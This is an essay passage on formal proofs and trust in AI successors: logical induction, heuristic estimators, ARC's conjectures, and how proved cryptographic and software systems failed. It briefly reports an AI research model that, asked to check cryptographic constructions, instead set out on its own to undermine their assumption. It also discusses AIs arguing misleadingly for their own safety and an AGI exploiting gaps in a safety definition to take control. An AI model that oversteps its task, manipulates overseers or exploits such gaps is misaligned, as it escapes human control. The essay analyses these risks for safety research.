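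This is the Löbian obstacle, which MIRI worked on partly because it was easy to state exactly. An agent that demands proofs will miss some safe successors whose safety has no proof, but the obstacle is worse, because the agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Even if we are quite sure that T is reliable, the agent can't use our confidence, because LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* equates trust between such agents with a formal proof that the successor's conclusions will be true.

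One workaround is to give the successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. Ten such layers allow ten generations of successors, but each must trust less mathematics than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor.

Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and three colleagues proved that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities without contradiction, provided it knows them only approximately. If the probability P(φ) of a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

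For example, let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) were less than 1/2, the system would be certain of that, so it would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were more than 1/2, the system would be certain that G was false, and P(G) would be 0. So P(G) must be 1/2. The system is certain that P(G) is within a millionth of 1/2, but not certain whether it is slightly below. Ordinary logic has no such middle value for a sentence that denies its own truth.

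The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but doesn't give a program for calculating them. It also concerns whether the system knows its own probabilities. An agent that knows it will be 99% sure of something still needs a reason to think it will be right. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but say he didn't show that such agents would approve their successors. They sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything.

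### A market in mathematical sentences

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, so a reasoner who follows the theory must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't computed the digit.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an exact standard for reasoners who have not yet worked everything out. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, and a process of deduction adds a few more theorems to a list.

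The traders in this market are programs. Each day, a trader uses the prices so far to compute what to buy and sell, and its running time must be polynomial in the number of days. We value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits its prices.

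Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can make a profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose T proves "A or B" but settles neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. At least one of them is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

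Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

| Property | Trader that would profit without it |
| --- | --- |
| The price of each sentence settles down | One that buys whenever the price is low and sells whenever it is high |
| In the limit, theorems have probability 1 | One that keeps buying a theorem whose price has settled at 95 cents |
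| If a quick program generates a series of theorems, their prices approach $1 long before anyone proves them | One that buys the next theorem in the series whenever it is cheap |
| If the digits of π are hard to predict, "the nth digit is a 7" ends up at about 10 cents | One that buys such sentences below 10 cents or sells them above |

A slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 illustrates the third property. T can't prove this in general, but it can prove it for any particular input by running the program, which might take centuries. After enough examples, a logical inductor assigns a high probability to the claim about the nth input by day n, however long the program would take to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas.

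A logical inductor can also price sentences about itself. One example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Traders should buy if the price is below 80 cents, since the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent endless swings by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, so at some price in between, a trader neither buys nor sells. As n grows, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on. As in Christiano's system, the paradox is avoided because nobody can read the value with perfect precision.

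The property closest to the Löbian problem is self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor assigns a sentence a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its later assigning that sentence more than 95%. An agent that relies on proofs in T can't make the corresponding inference about its own future proofs. But a logical inductor only assigns probabilities and doesn't choose actions, so this theorem doesn't determine which successors an agent should build.

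### What the criterion leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets their criterion. Each day it combines a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then finds prices at which this trader can make at most a tiny profit. Such prices must exist because the trader's orders change gradually as prices change. The algorithm is computable, but the researchers call its running time "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use.

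"Logical Induction" also proves that no algorithm can compute how long a logical inductor's probabilities will take to become accurate. If one could compute when the probability of any theorem would pass any given level, one could use the probabilities to decide which sentences are theorems, which no algorithm can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues take the number of properties that follow from their definition of a trustworthy reasoner as a sign that it is a good one. They collected 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner, some proposed as early as 1950. They designed their algorithm to meet only two of these, that it be computable and that efficient traders be unable to exploit it. They then proved that formal versions of ten others follow. The definition does very well by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness, and would be much less impressive if it had been written to meet each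 of those ten separately.

The twelve properties don't all support the definition independently, however. Most concern what happens in the limit, so they could all fail to rule out the same flaw. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. We could make it assign 99% to "1 + 1 = 3" every day for the first trillion days. It would still meet the criterion and have every property in the table, but nobody should trust it during that time. The agreement among the properties is therefore good evidence that the definition captures ideal reasoning given unlimited time, but hardly any evidence that a particular system which meets it reasons well now. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the definition captures "a portion" of good reasoning.

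Two of the wishes on the list also conflict, because no computable method can have beliefs that become fully consistent in the limit and also become certain of every universal statement as it sees more confirming examples. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the second wish. For example, a logical inductor based on Peano arithmetic becomes confident that no proof of a contradiction is shorter than a trillion symbols, or any other computable length. But the probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length never approaches 1. In exchange, we can add any consistent axiom later and still have a logical inductor.

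"Logical Induction" also doesn't meet its goals of efficiency and of a reasoner that can focus on the questions that matter for a decision. It describes two more of its 17 goals as unsettled, including how to answer questions about impossible situations, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.

### Good guesses about twin primes

Mathematicians often have strong reasons to believe something long before they can prove it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to say what makes such reasons good. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

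A number near N has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime. If we know nothing about how the primality of x and x + 2 are related, we can presume that they are independent and multiply the chances. For N equal to a million, ln N is about 13.8, so we expect

1,000,000 / 13.8² ≈ 5,200 pairs.

But the two events are related. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd half the time instead of the quarter we would expect from independence, which doubles the estimate. Neither is divisible by 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which happens 1/3 of the time instead of (2/3)² = 4/9, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The number 5 gives a factor of 15/16, 7 gives 35/36, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. The product of all these factors is about 1.32.

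Small numbers are also more likely to be prime than large ones, with a chance of about 1 in 7 near a thousand and 1 in 14 near a million. To allow for this, Hardy and Littlewood's estimate adds up 1/(ln x)² over the whole range instead of using its value at the end. PrimePages' *Twin Primes* gives their estimate and the true count.

| Method | Twin prime pairs below a million |
| --- | --- |
| Independence, using the chance at a million | About 5,200 |
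| The same, multiplied by 1.32 | About 6,900 |
| Multiplied by 1.32, with the chance varying with x | 8,248 |
| True count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is only 1% too high, although nobody has proved that the method works. But the same kind of argument can be completely wrong. It predicts about 5,200 pairs of primes that differ by 1, and infinitely many if there is no upper limit. There is only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one number in every pair is even. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a probability from such an argument accounts for bad luck but not for the chance that we have overlooked a connection.

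They want a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. A proof checker can only accept or reject a proof it is given, whereas an estimator always returns a guess, which better arguments can change. A logical inductor doesn't fill this role, because it would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when shown the argument above. It would give such arguments weight only after a track record showed that they usually made good predictions.

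### Wishes that conflict

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, but knew of no estimator with all six. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates (linearity), and if an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate should be at least 0 (respect for proofs). Repeating an argument shouldn't change the estimate, and if nothing suggests a connection between X and Y, the estimate of XY should be the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

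A plausible rule for making estimates can easily fail. Suppose an estimator always guesses the midpoint between the best bounds anyone has proved. Let A and B be 0 or 1, with nothing else known about them. Each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is also 0 or 1, so the estimator guesses 1/2 for each. The guesses add up to 2, but the products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.

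Treating everything as independent doesn't work either. Christiano and colleagues describe a small circuit whose output depends on three random bits. Multiplying probabilities at every gate gives about a 47% chance that it outputs 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate, attractive as that would be. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. A dishonest advocate could therefore mislead us by picking valid arguments that all push the estimate in the same direction. This is a concern for anyone who wants an AI to supply arguments for its own safety.

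Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), proves that some of the remaining wishes conflict. No efficient estimator can satisfy linearity and respect for proofs while keeping its probability estimates between 0 and 1, unless P = PP. If P = PP, a computer could quickly determine whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. It would also follow that P = NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

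If we drop the requirement that estimates stay between 0 and 1, a linear programming method can satisfy the other two requirements for circuits. But *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) concludes that these two are too weak, because an estimator can satisfy both and still be unreasonable. The paper suggests adding that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimate is too low, it should have given a higher one. Several exact versions of this idea "all seem inadequate in their current forms".

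In logical induction, the other desired properties follow from a single criterion. Nobody has found such a criterion for heuristic arguments, so researchers have had to keep trying different combinations of properties. Their list of properties was still useful, because Neyman needed exact versions of them to prove that three conflict.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

A more basic question is whether good heuristic arguments exist for everything we want to explain. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, we would expect an explanation. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into an exact conjecture about circuits.

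ARC first conjectured that an efficient checker could recognise short explanations for all circuits that output 1 for every input, but would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits. This version had two problems. Many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always give a constant output, so it isn't surprising when one always outputs 1. A checker could also succeed without any explanations, by trying a few random inputs and accepting if the output was always 1. ARC's second version fixed only the latter problem.

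The current version uses reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output. We would expect about a thousand successes. If the circuit behaved randomly, the chance of none at all would be about

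(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones. ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checker that accepts a reasonably short explanation for each circuit with the property, but accepts no such explanation for 99% of random circuits.

If the 99% were replaced by a requirement to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC allows some mistakes because a good explanation may only make the property likely. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, so that only the scrambled bits matter. If n is 10, 1,024 settings of those bits end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of still doing so after the scrambling. The circuit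 has the property if none of them does, and the chance of that is about 1/e, or 37%. The checker has to accept this explanation, even though most such circuits don't have the property.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. ARC wants to explain why a trained neural network performs so much better than a random one. If the conjecture were proved false, ARC would doubt that such explanations always exist and might change its research direction. It also admits that the conjecture might turn out true or false for a reason unrelated to explanations. It would then have to revise the definition again, as it did when a few random tests were enough to satisfy the first version.

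The online discussion version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* dates the conjecture to 2023 and says that ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. In March 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms.

### From definitions to a contest with sampling

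In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to a goal that it considered more concrete. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes to estimate neural networks' behaviour more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computing. The underlying principle, which the paper calls a "semi-formalization" of ARC's beliefs, is that for any kind of network, some "mechanistic" method should do at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that kind. A mechanistic method works from the network's internal structure.

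*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, spreads and more complicated statistics one layer at a time. It was more efficient than random sampling for wide networks, which have many units in each layer. The paper conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other way of making estimates, provided that it is also given the training history when the network is a trained one.

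Researchers can tell whether one method outperforms another by measuring error and computing time exactly, but they can't yet define exactly what makes a method mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that ARC has no clear definition. ARC's rough rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

The essay gives an example that involves estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 20. Sampling divides this total by 1,000 and gives an estimate of 0.02. The mechanistic method starts from a guess of 0 for every number and treats the scores as unrelated, so the 1,000 checked numbers give no information about the others. It divides the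 total by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000002. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is probably within about 0.0001 of zero, and the mechanistic estimate is far better. If there is a hidden pattern, the mechanistic estimate may be much worse until somebody points the pattern out.

ARC hopes to use such methods to estimate how often an AI would cause a catastrophe, even if it never causes one in tests, and then to train the AI until the estimate is low enough. But the 2026 result concerns random networks, which have not learned anything, unlike a dangerous AI. Most cryptographers also believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If training could hide an AI's reasoning in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record structure as it forms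 during training.

According to the Alignment Research Center's essay, the center does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. The essay's author thinks good examples on simple models would be a big success, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

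## How proved systems have failed in use

Hardly anyone relies on these definitions in a working system yet. But people have relied on proofs about encryption and software for decades, and attackers and testers have learned a lot about how proved systems fail.

### Security as a game

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave an exact meaning to "secure" for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. Cryptographers now usually state an equivalent definition as a game:

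1. A challenger creates a pair of keys and publishes the one for encrypting.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and shows the attacker the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guesses are right half the time. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better.

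This definition covers small leaks as well as large ones. An attacker who could tell only whether a message mentions money could win by choosing one message that does and one that doesn't. The definition also requires encryption to involve chance, which few people would have read into the word "secure". If a system always encrypts the same message in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages himself and see which result matches.

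An attacker can win this game against Rabin's 1979 system. The system encrypts a message, written as a number m, as the remainder when m² is divided by n, a public number that is the product of two secret primes. The proof linking it to factoring was about attackers who can recover whole messages. Suppose an attacker has a machine that finds square roots in this arithmetic. She picks a random number r, gives the machine the remainder of r², and gets back a root s. There are normally four roots, and the machine's answer can't depend on which one she picked, so half the time s is neither r nor n − r. The difference between r and s is then divisible by exactly one of the two primes, which she can find quickly.

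For example, let n be 77 and r be 10. The square of r is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Suppose the machine returns 32, whose square leaves the same remainder. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11.

Rivest's attack uses this proof to break the system. As MIRI recounts, he considered an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting something he has chosen. The user decrypts by finding square roots, so if the attacker gets her to decrypt r² and sees the answer, he can factor n and read all her messages. Rabin's theorem was true, but it applied to an attacker who had only the public key.

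In 1990 and 1991 cryptographers strengthened the game by letting the attacker ask for the decryption of anything except the encrypted message he has to identify. Many engineers considered such an attacker unrealistic until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a common format for messages encrypted with RSA. If a server decrypted a message and found the wrong format, it sent back an error. An attacker could work out what an encrypted message contained by sending the server up to about a million altered versions of it and noting which ones caused errors. A system secure in the stronger game resists this attack, because the attacker in that game sees full decryptions and can predict the error messages from them.

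| Definition | What the attacker may use | An attack it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rabin's, 1979 | The public key | Getting the owner to decrypt a chosen message |
| Goldwasser and Micali's, 1982 | The public key, but he only has to tell two messages apart | Learning from a server's errors |
| The stronger game, 1991 | Decryptions of everything except the message in question | Measuring the computer's power use or radiation |
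| Later "leakage" definitions | A limited amount of information about the secret key as well | Leaks that exceed the limit |

The definitions sometimes came before the attacks. The stronger game existed seven years before Bleichenbacher's attack, but his attack made engineers take the game seriously.

Some proofs also contained errors. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a type of digital signature with a proof that it was secure. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that anyone could easily break it. According to MIRI, the mistake was in a four-page proof.

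### Is "provable security" worth having?

Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, examined several typical results of this kind. In some cases the formal conclusion agreed with common sense, but in others they found convincing informal reasons to reject it. They concluded that the mathematicians' style of theorem and proof often has limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, reviewed fifteen years of such criticism. Their examples of inadequate definitions involve side channels, such as power use, and the padding that SSL/TLS, which secures web connections, adds to messages. They also discuss incomplete protocol descriptions, including Bluetooth's.

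Another of their subjects is tightness, or how much security a proof loses on the way from its assumption to its conclusion. Suppose the best method of solving some hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps. A proof shows that anyone who can forge a signature in t steps, after seeing q genuine ones, can solve the problem in t steps with a probability of 1/q. He would need about q attempts to succeed, so

t × q ≥ 2¹²⁸.

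If q is 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, the proof rules out only forgeries that take fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps. The scheme may be much stronger than that, but the theorem does not guarantee 2¹²⁸ steps of protection, even if an engineer chose her keys to provide it.

Oded Goldreich, a theoretical cryptographer, replied to an earlier version of the criticism in 2006. He thought it rested on philosophical mistakes and misunderstandings of the field. Ivan Damgård also defended the method in 2007. MIRI cites him for the view that reducing a scheme's security to a known problem is useful, even though the phrase "provable security" is misleading.

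The examples support that view better than either extreme. An engineer who abandons proofs still faces side channels and careless descriptions of protocols. The message format that Bleichenbacher attacked had no security proof. Trying to find one might well have exposed the weakness, because the designers would have had to decide what an attacker could learn from a server. But Koblitz and Menezes are right that "provably secure" is a bad summary of a theorem that covers one kind of attacker and relies on an unproved assumption.

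### Assumptions that turned out to be false

Rabin's theorem is conditional on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. Such an assumption can survive for decades and still be wrong. One example concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Computer scientists had found only improvements too small to lower the exponent, and they adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower it. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps.

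*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent for 3SUM would save less than 2% of the steps, and the methods have so much fixed overhead that they may be useless in practice. But the hypotheses had ruled out any exponent below 2 for 3SUM or 3 for APSP, and many other results relied on them.

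Consider the problem of finding three points on a straight line among n points in a plane. Anyone who could solve it quickly could also solve 3SUM quickly, by turning each number x into the point (x, x³). The line through the points for a and b has a slope of a² + ab + b², and the line through the points for a and c has a slope of a² + ac + c². The difference between the slopes is

(b − c)(a + b + c).

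If the three numbers are different, the points therefore lie on one line exactly when a + b + c = 0. This argument is still valid, but it is no longer a reason to think that nobody could solve the geometric problem in much less than n² steps. Nobody has found a faster method for that problem, so whether one exists is open again. Some other problems are equivalent to 3SUM or to finding shortest routes, and these now have faster methods too.

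Many researchers had been especially confident that one problem about triangles in networks was hard, because solving it quickly would refute two seemingly independent hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams found a fast method for a lopsided version of that problem, which refuted both hypotheses. Lower bounds supported by both hypotheses therefore lost both supports at once. A third popular hypothesis, about how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula can be true, is unaffected, as are the results that depend on it.

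Mathematicians had proved that 3SUM requires about n² steps for certain restricted algorithms, which are allowed to do little more than compare sums of a few of the numbers. Those theorems are still true, but they don't cover the new method, which disguises the numbers and counts triangles by multiplying matrices.

An Anthropic research model found the original algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depended on a related assumption, and it instead found a way to undermine the assumption, without human help. The main evidence for these hypotheses had been decades of failed human attempts to refute them. That record is weaker evidence of what AI systems will fail to find, so conditional proofs may not last as long as they used to. Alman and Vassilevska Williams see the refutation as a success for their field, because the hypotheses "were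 made to be tested" and the connections between problems turned one algorithm into many.

### The dispute over proving programs

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using the theorem elsewhere. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection. He argued that a proof can establish something about an abstract algorithm, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn how it behaves only from experience. Ten computer scientists signed a letter of protest in response.

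Proof assistants have answered much of the 1979 argument, because a machine can check proofs that people would find too tedious. But people still have to read the theorem. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher on verification, needed about a week to understand the main theorem about one operating-system kernel well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

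Murray and van Oorschot distinguish between a proof and a real system in much the same way as Fetzer. Proofs about software, for example, usually assume that a memory cell changes only when the program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, an attacker violates this assumption by repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip to change data in a neighbouring row, which breaks the system without refuting the theorem.

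Fetzer was right that no proof can rule this out, but we can't infer from his argument how often it happens. Two groups of testers have since collected evidence on that.

### A verified compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random programs in the language C. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, because correct compilers can produce different results for them.

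In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. All 11 crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its steps preserve the meaning of a program.

CompCert's mistranslations came from two places. Six bugs were in the part that first reads the C program, which the developers had not verified. It mistranslated a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to either 0 or 1, for instance, and returned "no". Two more involved the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has room for only 16 bits, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The developers' formal description of the processor left out this limit. (Another program, the assembler, caught the error.)

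Csmith's designers aimed it mainly at the middle of a compiler, which rearranges the program to run faster. They found bugs in that part of every other compiler but found none in CompCert's, even after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, the newest version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could no longer find mistranslations. The absence of bugs in exactly the part with the proof is much better evidence than the total bug counts, which can't be compared fairly because the testers spent most of their effort on two popular compilers whose developers fixed bugs quickly. CompCert's main developer responded to the six bugs by extending the proof to cover some of the steps where they had occurred.

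### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules meant to keep the copies consistent when messages get lost or machines crash. Such protocols are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, disrupted the network and the disk, and checked whether each bug they found in one system also occurred in the others.

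| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and other resources | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The verification tools | 3 | If the program that searched for proofs crashed, another tool reported that everything had passed |
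| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The bug in IronFleet's specification is a real-world version of the empty list that counts as sorted. IronFleet filtered out repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. With that change, a customer's payment could have gone through twice. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because the property they had proved, as they understood it, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once.

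One of the 11 connection bugs was in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. If a server crashed and restarted more than 500,000 requests behind, the function that listed the requests it had missed ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The function was correct for a computer with unlimited memory, just as Bentley's binary search was correct for integers of unlimited size.

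Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching the verified systems' protocols for errors and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs, and 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. They suggest, plausibly, that the difference arises because a mistake in verified code goes undetected only if the specification or the tools contain another mistake that happens to hide it.

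A formal specification alone does not give this protection. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes bugs in programs that follow Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft's formal specification is incomplete, and programmers who had not verified their code made wrong assumptions when implementing the protocol.

### The fine print on seL4

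seL4 is the kernel that took Pierce a week to understand. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. According to Norrish (2014), seL4 has 9,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took 25 person-years. Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside phrases such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's website carefully explains why the proofs don't justify such claims. The blog post *Formal methods and LLM generated mathematical proofs* (2026) also criticises some claims about verified systems as exaggerated.

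In 2012 the seL4 team completed another proof, which showed that the kernel can stop separate groups of programs from passing information to each other. The proof assumes that the kernel has turned off interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a response, so programs have to keep checking each device. The proof also doesn't cover timing, so one program might still send a message to another by varying how long the other waits.

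The team warned in print that the proof might miss a hidden channel if the processor had storage that the kernel never read. Within a month, Anna Lyons found one. The ARM processor keeps a small record of certain memory operations, and the kernel failed to clear it when switching programs, so one program could set the record and the next could test it. The team had left this record out of their processor model because the kernel never used it. Others then began a proof over a much fuller model to find out whether the processor had more storage of this kind.

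This case shows both the benefit of writing assumptions down and the danger of leaving one out. The team had described the gap before anyone knew it mattered, and could repair the model once they knew. But if one assumption fails, it is hard to tell how much of a proof's value remains. As of 2018, nobody had proved a version of seL4's information-flow theorem that allowed interrupts. Someone who needed both memory protection and interrupts might have expected most of the theorem to hold, but had no proof that it did.

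Researchers can also change a system in order to prove something about it. In 2018 Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. They added a message to the protocol so that standard methods of proof would work. Their theorem was about an altered protocol that nobody was using, and an outsider could not tell from the proof alone whether the extra message stopped a real attack or only made the proof easier. Murray and van Oorschot ask how many changes made for the sake of a proof also stop attacks, and find almost no research on it. Some changes might do harm. The seL4 team added a new way of sharing processor time in order to prove that programs could not communicate through storage, and noted that this change might let programs communicate through timing.

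### Which failures matter most

Most failures in software with machine-checked proofs came from a mismatch between the model and the things around the proved code, such as a disk, a network or a processor. Errors in the reasoning itself were the smallest problem. Yang and colleagues found no mistranslations in the proved middle of CompCert, and Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the proved protocols. The faults in the verification tools were in the programs around the proof checker, not in the checker itself.

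However, the bug counts probably understate the trouble with definitions, because specification bugs can be harder to notice than crashes. Neither of the two specification bugs had made a server crash or return a wrong answer, and testers found them only because they went looking. In cryptography, where opponents search for whatever a definition leaves out, inadequate definitions accounted for a much larger share of the recorded failures. An advanced AI under pressure to reach a goal might be more like such an opponent than like a faulty disk.

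Chlipala, in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, gives two reasons to be less worried about specifications. First, even a weak theorem can exclude serious attacks. Suppose a program finds the shortest route on a map, and we prove only that it returns a list of places on the map. An attacker who could overwrite the program's memory and run his own code could make it return anything, and the theorem would be false, so proving it rules out that attack. Second, when engineers join the proofs for the hardware and the software, nobody has to trust the specification of the interface between them. A joined proof would probably have exposed CompCert's PowerPC error, because the engineers would have failed to prove that the processor could carry out the instruction.

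But joining proofs removes only the internal specifications. People must still judge the outermost one, which describes what the whole system should do to the world. For a route finder or a kernel, that description covers inputs, outputs and perhaps time, but for an AGI it would have to cover people.

The people who wrote these specifications also had an easier job than anyone trying to define safe AGI. Nearly everyone agrees that a server shouldn't lose data and that a stranger shouldn't be able to read a private message, so they could see that a definition allowing either needed repair. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues reported, the developers disputed only one, the missing requirement in IronFleet, and that dispute was over what a word meant. There would be many more such disputes over a word like "manipulative". Cryptographers also learned from systems that attackers had broken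 and replaced them, but if the first serious gap in a definition of "safe" let an AGI take control, there might be no chance to write a better one.

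## What AI-written proofs and specifications show

Until recently, machine-checked proofs took more labour than almost anyone could spare. The proof for seL4 took about a person-year for every 360 lines of code. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

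When proofs take so little effort to produce, people can ask for one whenever they have a specification. But they still need the specification, and AI now writes many of those too.

### Programs written from specifications

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models could write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. The researchers call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model works from a plain-English description. One of them, Max Tegmark, had already argued that proof is the only path to controllable AGI.

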